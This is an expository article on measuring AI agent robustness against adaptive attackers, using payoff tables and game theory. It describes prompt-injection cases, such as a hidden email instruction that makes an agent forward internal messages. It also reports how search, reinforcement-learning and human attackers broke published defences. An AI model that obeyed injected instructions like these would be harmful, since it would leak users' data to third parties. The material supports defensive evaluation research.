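# Evaluating the robustness of AI agents against adversaries that adapt

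## Attackers, defenders and the table of results between them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes it as a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output (often by running a tool the model has selected, such as a web browser or a code interpreter) and feeds the result into the next prompt. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps doing its job, and only its job, while an attacker tries to make it fail. Robustness is fairly simple to measure if the attacker always tries the same things. It is harder to measure when the attacker studies the agent and changes method, and harder still when the developer changes the agent in response. Most of the concepts for handling this come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

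### Agents that read untrusted text

Agents can be attacked through what they read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition in attacking agents, note that agents now process material such as emails, documents and code repositories in high-stakes settings. Outsiders can write all three. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in such material and the agent follows it against the user's wishes. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's limits.

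Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the AI company's safety report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives an example of prompt injection. An attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an address. When the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to pick a victim.

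In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully fixed. The post compares it with SQL injection, in which attackers slip commands into database queries. Programmers solved that problem by making the database treat certain input as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such division between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in outside material doesn't work either, because some of those instructions are legitimate. For example, a website may ask for a confirmation code it has just emailed, and the agent has to get the code to finish the task.

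So developers reduce the risk without removing it, and somebody has to measure how much is left.

### Counting successful attacks

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, describes the usual test. The agent gets a user's request and a set of tools. The attacker controls what one or more of the tools return, and plants text there. When the episode ends, one check determines whether the agent did what the user asked, and another determines whether the attacker achieved their goal, such as leaking a file. The attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker achieves that goal.

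Checking whether the agent completed the user's task matters as much as checking whether it completed the attacker's, because an agent that stops calling tools or gives up early will have a very low attack success rate but be useless. When Dhouib and colleagues applied their training to Gemma, an open model from Google, the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. The rise in completed tasks rules out the possibility that attacks failed merely because the model was doing less.

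An attack success rate should also be reported with the number of attempts. On a benchmark built from attacks in public competitions, Anthropic reports that an attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in only 9.26% of all attempts, but at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

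The success rate also varied widely between scenarios, which the overall figure of 9.26% doesn't show. If every attempt had had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have broken them all. Nine were never broken, so the successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for agents, avoids this problem by reporting the success rate for each scenario as a function of the attempt budget.

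### Two defences and two attacks

A policy is a complete rule for how an agent acts in every situation. A deployed model and its safeguards together count as one policy, so changing the filter in front of the model creates a different policy. The defender is the system under test, and the attacker is whoever tries to make it fail. A payoff is the number each side gets from a given pairing of attacker and defender. Here both payoffs come from the attack success rate, and a higher rate raises the attacker's payoff and lowers the defender's.

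Suppose there are two defences, D1 and D2, and two attacks, A1 and A2, with one attempt per test case. A payoff table puts the defenders in rows, the attackers in columns and the measured result of each pairing in the cells:

| Attack success rate | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10% | 80% |
| D2 | 70% | 20% |

A tester who knows only A1 will conclude that D1 is far better, 10% against 70%, while one who knows only A2 will conclude that D2 is far better, 20% against 80%. Running both attacks and taking the plain average gives a tie, with (10 + 80)/2 = 45% for D1 and (70 + 20)/2 = 45% for D2. The tie depends on the equal split, so changing the mix of attacks changes the ranking even though the defences stay the same. If 60 of every 100 test cases use A1, D1 does better, 38% against 50%. If 60 of every 100 use A2, D2 does better, 40% against 52%.

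Something similar happens with real systems. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan, and Anthropic ran an older and a newer version of it on the same 40 scenarios. These are the shares of successful attempts, at 200 attempts per scenario, for models with reasoning switched on and without the extra filters that scan for injected instructions:

| Attack success rate | Older Shade | Newer Shade |
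|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the newer one. However, a safety classifier routes many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 row hit that older model. The row is therefore a fair measurement of the policy that users get, but a poor measurement of Fable 5.1 on its own.

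The newer Shade does better than the older one against both systems, so an attacker with both versions would always use the newer, and a defender could prepare for that. In the invented table, the better attack depends on whether D1 or D2 is running, which is the harder case.

### Attackers who respond

A static test uses attacks that were fixed before the defence was known, such as a list of 500 planted emails given to every new agent. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker adjusts to each defence, most earlier agent benchmarks use fixed attack content. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence under test. If D1 blocks A1, for example, the attacker moves to A2. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker should spend considerable resources searching for an attack that works, since a cursory adaptive attack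 can miss what a thorough one would find.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences that did best on a static benchmark had low attack success rates there, but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The static benchmark had 420 cases. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40, chosen for being vulnerable, because running every attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Some of the gap may therefore come from harder cases.

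Co-adaptation goes further by letting each side adjust to the other's latest policy. A developer patches the hole that A2 exploits, attackers look for another, and the developer patches again. Some laboratories now do this during training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents a method that continuously trains a defending model against an attacking model that keeps adapting to it.

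In *MAGIC* (2026), another method for training an attacker and a defender together, the attacker moves first by picking a prompt, and the defender replies after seeing it. Nasr and colleagues have the attacker moving second because they count the developer's choice of policy as the first move. The attacker studies that policy and writes a prompt, and the policy then produces a reply. Since a policy already covers every prompt that might arrive, the reply involves no new decision by the developer, so in a robustness test the attacker moves last.

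### Strategies and equilibrium

Game theory has terms for describing this back-and-forth. The definitions here follow *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of methods for building games from simulation results. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A whole policy, such as D1, counts as one strategy.

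A pure strategy means always choosing the same option, such as D1. A mixed strategy means choosing among options at random with stated probabilities, and its payoff is the average over the draws. For example, a developer could flip a fair coin at the start of each session and run D1 on heads and D2 on tails. If the attacker can't see the coin, A1 succeeds (10 + 70)/2 = 40% of the time and A2 succeeds (80 + 20)/2 = 50% of the time. The attacker's best success rate is therefore 50%, which is lower than the 80% possible against D1 alone or the 70% possible against D2 alone.

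A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent strategy. A2 is the attacker's best response to D1, and D2 is the defender's best response to A2. Regret is what a player could gain by switching to the best alternative while the others stay put. Writing $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff, $\sigma_i$ for that player's current strategy and $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, it is

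$$\epsilon_i(\sigma) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) - u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

An attacker using A1 against D1 has a regret of 70 percentage points, because A1 succeeds 10% of the time and A2 would succeed 80%.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone, so everyone's regret is zero. Wellman and colleagues illustrate a two-player game with two concertgoers choosing between Bach and Stravinsky. If both go to Bach, one gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both go to Stravinsky, the numbers swap, and if they split up, both get nothing. Going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both equilibria, because switching concerts alone would leave either person with nothing.

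The concert game is general-sum, meaning the players' payoffs need not offset each other, so both can gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The D1/D2 table is zero-sum if this holds for every successful attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a zero-sum setup, in which the defending model maximizes a single reward and the attacking model minimizes it, whereas *MAGIC* gives the two sides separate rewards. Real deployments are probably general-sum, because a developer also cares whether the agent finishes its users' tasks, and an attacker has to spend resources on each attempt. The zero-sum version is a simplification, but it is useful for estimating how bad things could get.

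The D1/D2 table has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Starting from D1 against A1, the attacker gains by switching to A2, the defender then gains by switching to D2, the attacker by going back to A1, and the defender by going back to D1. This cycle visits all four cells, so in each cell one side gains by switching. The table resembles rock-paper-scissors, whose results game theorists call intransitive because no single scale of strength can reproduce them. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed, so this game must have an equilibrium that involves randomizing.

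### Three questions about the same defence

People who call a system "robust" may be answering any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same system.

A static test measures well how a system does on a given list of attacks. It takes few resources, can be repeated, and shows whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability. Its result applies only to that list, for example that D1 stops 90% of A1 attempts. Dhouib and colleagues make this limit explicit by stating that they consider static attacks, chosen independently of the defended model. A list can also mislead when used to compare systems, because of where its attacks came from. Anthropic notes that models which took part in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because participants had tailored many of the attacks to them, so it leaves those models out of its comparison.

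A system can be judged by how it does against the best attack on it. If A1 and A2 are the only attacks, the best one succeeds 80% of the time against D1 and 70% against D2, so D2 does better even though the averages tie. Exploitability, the standard measure of this kind, compares this worst result with what the defender could have guaranteed. In practice nobody has the full set of attacks, so a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. NIST warns that evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find. For example, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same scenarios when Gray Swan used a better-trained attacker than the older Shade. The low rate reflected the older Shade's limits at least as much as Opus 5's robustness.

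A test can also make the attacker too strong. Both versions of Shade trained on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test. Most real attackers lack that advantage, and Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive. The value of a claim about the best attack therefore depends on how well it describes the attacker, including what the attacker could see, how many attempts it had and how long it trained.

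A single round of testing, however strong the attacker, can't show how a system performs after both sides have adjusted many times. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* seems to answer this with a proof that every reply is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply and zero or more for a safe one. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must already be doing at least that well. But then the defender would gain by switching to a policy that always replies safely, which contradicts the definition of equilibrium.

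The argument is sound, but it assumes that a safe reply is always available and that the reward correctly recognizes one, and it leaves open whether training ever reaches the equilibrium. In the D1/D2 table, two sides that keep switching to their best responses never reach it. After four switches they are back at D1 against A1, where the attack success rate is 10%, and a developer who tested at that moment could report excellent results. To claim that the defence has improved over the rounds, the developer would have to save the earlier attacks and rerun them, and A2 would still succeed 80% of the time.

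## Why the attacker must be allowed to answer the defence

A developer who reports a 10% attack success rate for D1 has tested it against A1, an attack chosen without knowing that D1 would be in use. The figure describes the risk to users only if real attackers also choose their attacks without knowing the defence, and many of them can find out what it is first.

An attacker can usually probe a deployed policy before attacking in earnest. Anyone can open an account with a public email agent or coding assistant, feed it planted text and watch what it does. Changing the attack afterwards is quick, since rewriting an email takes minutes, while the policy stays the same until the developer releases a new one. The attacker therefore chooses an attack after the developer has chosen a defence, so the defence should be judged by the success rate of the best attack on it.

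Any of these steps can fail. An agent that reads only a company's internal documents may give outsiders nothing to learn from. Some attackers send the same message to everybody and never look at the results, and a static test describes them fairly well. A developer who monitors traffic may block an account before its owner has learned enough. But a developer who calls a system robust without qualification is also claiming that it withstands attackers who do adapt, and a static test can't support that claim.

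Developers respond too, by patching. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) work out when enough patching would close every attack. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, testing finds each unpatched one with probability at least $\epsilon$ per round, every patch works, and no patch undoes an earlier one. The chance that any attack is still open after $t$ rounds is then at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each per round, 991 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none is left.

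This result holds only if the list of attacks is finite. If longer conversations and new tools keep adding to the list, the defender still patches each attack eventually, but at every moment some other attack may work, and the attacker needs only one. Each patch also creates a new policy that the attacker can study.

### The best guarantee in the running example

In the invented table, attackers who can study D1 will use A2, which succeeds 80% of the time, instead of A1, which succeeds 10% of the time. Against D2, they will use A1, which succeeds 70% of the time, instead of A2, which succeeds 20% of the time. A defender who must choose a single defence that attackers can study should therefore choose D2, which limits the attackers' success rate to 70%.

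A secret coin flip for each session lowers this to 50%, and a better choice of odds lowers it further. Let $p$ be the probability of running D1. The two attacks then succeed at these rates:

$$\text{A1: } 10p + 70(1-p) = 70 - 60p, \qquad \text{A2: } 80p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 60p.$$

Raising $p$ makes A1 succeed less often and A2 more often. The attacker will use whichever attack has the higher success rate, so the developer wants the two rates to be equal, which happens at $p = 5/12$. Both attacks then succeed 45% of the time. At any other $p$, one of them succeeds more than 45% of the time.

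The attacker can also guarantee 45% by using each attack half the time. The two defences tied on a plain average because an equal split happens to be the attacker's best mixture in this table. With other numbers, the plain average would not measure how each defence performs against the attacker's best mixture.

The developer can safely publish the 5/12 probability, because an attacker who knows it still succeeds in 45% of sessions whichever attack they use. Only the outcome of each draw has to stay secret. If a harmless test message reveals which defence is running, the attacker can pick the right attack every time and will succeed in $\frac{5}{12} \times 80 + \frac{7}{12} \times 70 \approx 74\%$ of sessions, which is worse for the developer than shipping D2 alone.

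| What the developer does | What the attacker knows when choosing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ships D1 | The defence | 80% |
| Ships D2 | The defence | 70% |
| Draws D1 or D2 at random, but the result leaks | The defence | 74% |
| Draws D1 or D2 at random, in secret | Only the probabilities | 45% |
| Picks the defence after seeing the attack | Nothing, because the attacker goes first | 20% at most |

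### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy before the other side, the follower, moves. According to *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016), the leader must be unable to go back on the commitment, and the follower must see it before moving. A developer who releases a model that outsiders can study comes close to meeting both conditions, at least until the next update.

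When each side must choose a single option, going second improves either side's result by 50 percentage points. If the developer goes first, its best result is 70%. If the attacker goes first, the developer can answer A1 with D1 and A2 with D2, so the attacker's best result is 20%.

With mixed strategies the gap closes completely. This is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write $r(d, a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $d$, and let $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$ be mixed strategies for the defender and the attacker. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options,

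$$\min_{\sigma_D} \max_{a} r(\sigma_D, a) = \max_{\sigma_A} \min_{d} r(d, \sigma_A).$$

On the left side of the equation, the defender commits to a mixture and the attacker responds with the best attack on it. On the right, the attacker commits to a mixture and the defender responds. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 45% here. Going second no longer helps, because the follower can't do better than this value against the leader's best mixture. Conitzer points out that in such games the best mixtures to commit to are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies.

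Conitzer also distinguishes committing to a mixed strategy, where the follower knows the probabilities but not the draw, from randomizing over what to commit to, where the follower sees the result. A developer who flips a coin once and ships the winner is doing the second. The leader never has a reason to randomize in the second way, because it could commit to the best single option instead. In the running example, flipping the 5/12 coin once gives 74% on average, against 70% for shipping D2.

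Most deployed agents are closer to the single-option case. Language model outputs are usually somewhat random, but the measured success rates already include that randomness, and nobody has tuned it to make the available attacks equally effective. The order of moves therefore matters for a fixed, observable model, and the attacker moves last.

Outside zero-sum games, committing first can even be an advantage. In Conitzer's example, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. These are their payoffs, with the row player's first:

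| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the row player always prefers Up, so the column player picks Left and each gets 1. If the row player instead commits to Down first, the column player's best answer is Right, and the row player gets 2. If the row player commits to playing Down just over half the time and Up otherwise, Right is still the best answer, and the row player's average payoff rises to almost 2.5. A defender can gain in the same way when a visible commitment leads the attacker to do something less harmful, such as going elsewhere.

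The defender should also play the same strategy under both orders in some games that aren't zero-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows this for one class of security games, although the attacker's strategy changes depending on whether the defender commits to a mixture first or both sides move at once.

### Secret draws and repeated attempts

The 45% guarantee covers a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can benefit from resubmitting the same input. If a randomized defence holds with probability $p$ on each try, it holds $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. A defence that holds 99% of the time survives 100 tries only 37% of the time. A deterministic defence produces the same result every time, so resubmitting the same input doesn't help the attacker.

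In the running example, this can quickly cancel the benefit of a secret mixture. Suppose that an attack on a test case always has the same result against the same defence, and that A2 beats D2 only in cases where it also beats D1. An attacker who keeps sending A2 to new sessions, each with a fresh draw, succeeds in 45% of cases on the first try, 60% within two tries, 68% within three and 73% within four, eventually approaching 80%. If the developer used only D2, an attacker who kept sending A1 would never get past 70%. The developer could keep the same draw for each account, but then the attacker would have time to find out which defence the account has.

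Lucas and colleagues ran their experiments on image classifiers. One defence adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Under repeated attack, it became less accurate than a version with fixed noise. They also tested whether randomness helped at all by fixing the noise in three defences. Accuracy barely fell for two of them. For the third, accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, though alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%. It isn't clear how far these results apply to language-model agents, but repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success against any defence that makes a fresh random draw each time.

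### Why *MAGIC* puts the defender second

In *MAGIC*, the defender moves second, choosing a reply $y_D$ to the attacker's prompt $y_A$. The researchers look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy $\pi_D^*$ is a best response to every single prompt, including prompts that the attacker would never send:

$$\pi_D^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)} \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)}\left[r_D(y_A, y_D)\right] \quad \text{for every } y_A,$$

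where $r_D$ is the defender's reward, negative for unsafe replies. The attacker then picks the prompts that do best given those replies. If every prompt has at least one safe reply available, such as a refusal, the defender never replies unsafely at this equilibrium, because switching to the safe reply would earn a higher reward.

This order is correct for single messages, even though the developer fixed in advance the rule that turns prompts into replies. The order would not matter if that rule gave the best reply to every prompt. In the running example, such a rule would detect which attack was used, answer A1 with D1 and A2 with D2, and hold the attacker to 20%. The table has no such rule, so the guarantee from a single defence is 70%.

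The theorem is correct, but it describes a defender that can already recognize every attack, which is the hard part. *MAGIC* acknowledges that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models. It approximates the equilibrium by training each side in turn while holding the other fixed, and that process can fall into cycles.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) divides longer conversations into rounds. In each round, the defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it and writes a follow-up. A reply that deflects a harmful request may be safe in itself but still give the attacker something to build on, so the defender has to plan for the next prompt as well as answer the current one.

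### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The largest test of what attackers gain by adapting to a defence is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some filter inputs or outputs with a separate classifier, and some hide a secret in the process and check whether an attack disturbs it. In the original papers, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero.

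The attacks all work by proposing candidate texts, scoring how each one does against the defended system, keeping the best and trying again. The researchers used four versions of this loop and chose for each defence the ones they thought most likely to work:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes. It gets five tries per session, in 32 sessions per test case.
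- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per test case.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, the reported attack success rate on the static AgentDojo benchmark was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%.

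The detailed results for prompt injection show how little the static test had measured. The static attack here is a single template that comes with AgentDojo, and the search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo cases:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
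| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that look for injected instructions. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls.

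On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate in the static test is 0% with every defence and with none, so the test can't show whether any of them helps. Under search, the rates range from 47% to 75%. At least some of the defences therefore help, but how much depends heavily on the underlying model. PIGuard has the lowest rate on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without any defence.

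Knowing how the defence works also helped the attacker, though trial and error alone achieved most of the success. In one test, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any information about how MELON works. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, the attack found texts that have a different effect in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The results of the human competition depend heavily on how successes are counted. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model tested. But on the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. As the researchers note, hundreds of people trying independently have an advantage over one run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%,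 slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than it.

The study left out CaMeL and similar systems, which have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that planted text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded them because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Even an attacker who adapts to such a defence can do little against it. But these systems suit a limited set of tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next.

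### A smaller gap, and why it is hard to read

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, published in June 2026, found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. The researchers took the highest success rate against each defence and averaged these rates across the defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

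Testing the adaptive attacks on 40 especially vulnerable cases may exaggerate the gap. The researchers chose cases in which at least one fixed attack had already beaten the undefended model, so an attacker who tried each fixed attack in turn should have beaten the undefended Qwen model in all 40. The strongest adaptive attack beat it in only 57.5%. The adaptive attacks were evidently far from the best available, so the true gap could also be larger than the one measured.

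The results for MetaSecAlign support the same conclusion. The strongest attack in the June study, a search modelled on the one Nasr and colleagues used, succeeded 25% of the time against MetaSecAlign on Qwen. The original search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign on a much larger Llama model. The June study allowed 200 queries per case, compared with 800 in the earlier study, but this probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because the earlier search typically needed only 37 queries to succeed. Differences in the base models, the cases and the skill of the language model writing the attacks seem more likely explanations. Adaptive attackers vary widely in strength, and a weak one can make a defence look good, much as a static list of attacks can.

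### First attempts and later ones

An attacker who adapts also gets more attempts, and a higher success rate might come from the extra attempts alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that can separate the effect of adapting from the effect of extra attempts. It has 21 scenarios, such as an assistant that decides on conference papers while the attacker controls an author's reply to the reviewers. A language model plays the attacker for up to 15 rounds. The attacker receives the defender's earlier replies and whether each counted as a success, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous one.

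Three models played both roles, with five battles for each scenario and pairing, or 945 in total. These are the shares of battles that the attacker had won by a given round:

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

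A test that stopped after the first round would have found almost nothing. The rates were still rising at round 15, so they aren't upper limits. Opus does slightly worse than GPT-5.4 at ten rounds and slightly better at fifteen, but the differences are too small to mean much. The rates also depend on the scoring. A broader check for leaked secrets raises the overall rate from 11.4% to 16.1%. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives somewhat higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

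Jain and colleagues tested whether learning mattered by rerunning three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker. Both had 15 attempts, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the replies. That attacker won 13 of 36 battles, and the other won none. This is the most direct evidence that attackers gain by changing method after probing, though the experiment was small. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, so the gain probably depends on how well the attacker uses what it learns.

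Attacks also tended to work better against the model they were developed against. When the researchers resent the messages from 62 successful battles unchanged, they succeeded in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against the other two. A developer who tests a new model with attacks that worked on somebody else's model will therefore tend to overestimate its robustness. The success rate varied between pairs of models, though. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

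Giving the defender a memory of the earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. But the defender loses that memory if the attacker can open a new session at any time, so a developer should count on this benefit only where something links the sessions.

### Unlimited attackers and limited claims

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, which invites the objection that nobody faces an attacker with unlimited resources. They respond that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and that security research has long assumed an attacker who knows the design and has enough computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as with encryption. But that means computation beyond the reach of current technology,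 not a few days on rented hardware. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet this standard.

The paper's own data give a better answer to the objection that real attackers don't have unlimited resources. When the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model (14 for Gemini with Spotlighting). An ordinary attacker could easily make that many queries, so for most of these defences the attack doesn't require unlimited resources.

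The objection is stronger when it concerns the attacker's information. When the search attacked the filters, the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, and in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues the attacker learned after each round whether it had succeeded. An attacker who plants text on a web page may never find out what the agent did with it. Real providers can also notice a run of suspicious messages and close the account. A test that gives the attacker more feedback or more attempts than these conditions allow measures a worst case, which is useful to know but may be far from what most users face.

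A developer can then reasonably make a narrower claim, provided they state what resources the attacker had. In the payoff table, a limit on resources removes the columns for attacks that exceed it. If A2 needs more than any expected attacker has, only A1 is left, and D1 does hold attackers to 10%. The claim holds while A2 stays out of reach, but fails as soon as somebody publishes a version that those attackers have the resources to run.

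Even when testers report the success rate at several budgets, as *AutoPI* does, a rate that stops rising may only show that one method of attack has reached its limit. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but people then broke the scenarios in which it had failed.

Majumdar and Chavan offer another way to use a budget, which is to ask when attacking stops being worth the money. In their model, the defender commits first to how fast it finds and repairs weaknesses, and the attacker then decides how much effort $a$ to spend on looking for one. Effort costs $c$ per unit, paid in advance, and each unit finds the weakness at rate $r$. The defender finds it at rate $m$, and if the attacker gets there first, repairs the damage at rate $\mu$. The attacker earns $v$ for each unit of time until the repair. Their expected profit is the chance of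 getting there first, times the earnings until the repair, minus the cost:

$$U(a) = \frac{ra}{ra + m} \cdot \frac{v}{\mu} - ca.$$

Each additional unit of effort helps less than the one before, so if the first bit of effort doesn't pay, none will. At $a = 0$, the gain per unit of effort is $vr/(m\mu)$. The attacker therefore stays away when

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}.$$

Suppose, for example, that hiring one attacker costs $10,000, that this person needs ten days on average to find the weakness, and that exploiting it earns $5,000 a day. Then $vr/c = 5{,}000 \times 0.1 / 10{,}000 = 0.05$. A defender who also needs ten days on average to find the weakness, and two days to repair a breach, has $m\mu = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, which is just enough to deter the attack. If the repair takes eight days instead, the attacker's best choice is to hire one person, who finds the weakness before the defender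 half the time, for an expected profit of $10,000.

In this model, the defender can deter an attacker by repairing the weakness faster, even if it is no harder to find. Users' protection therefore depends on repair speed as well as a low attack success rate. Deterring every attack may cost the defender more than the losses it prevents, in which case the defender does better to accept some attacks.

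A claim of this kind depends on the attacker's finances, which the developer doesn't control and has to guess. Prompt injection makes the guess harder because one planted email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each inbox is worth as much to the attacker as the first, $v$ rises a thousandfold while the cost of finding the attack stays the same. The defender's $m\mu$ then has to rise a thousandfold too.

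## Exploitability: how much the best counter-strategy gains

Exploitability is the gap between the success rate of the best attack on a defence and the value of the game, $V$, which is the lowest rate the defender could have guaranteed. With $r(\sigma_D, a)$ again standing for the success rate of attack $a$ against the defence or mixture $\sigma_D$, the exploitability of $\sigma_D$ in a zero-sum game is

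$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_D) = \max_a r(\sigma_D, a) - V, \qquad V = \min_{\sigma} \max_a r(\sigma, a).$$

In the running example, $V$ is 45%. Always playing D2 concedes 70%, so its exploitability is 70 − 45 = 25 percentage points.

| Defence | Best attack on it | Attack success rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always D1 | A2 | 80% | 35 points |
| Always D2 | A1 | 70% | 25 points |
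| Secret fair coin | A2 | 50% | 5 points |
| Secret draw, D1 with probability 5/12 | Either | 45% | 0 points |

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) also applies the idea to a pair of policies, by averaging how far each player falls short of what it could have guaranteed. Suppose the defender always plays D2 and the attacker always plays A1. The defender could have held the attacker to 45%, but the attacker can get 70% against D2, so the defender falls short by 25 points. The attacker could have guaranteed 45% but gets only 10% if the defender switches to D1, so it falls short by 35 points. The average is 30. A tester can calculate this average without knowing $V$, because $V$ cancels when the two shortfalls are added: (70 − 45) + (45 − 10) = 70 − 10 = 60, and half of that is 30.

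### Average strength, regret and attack success rate

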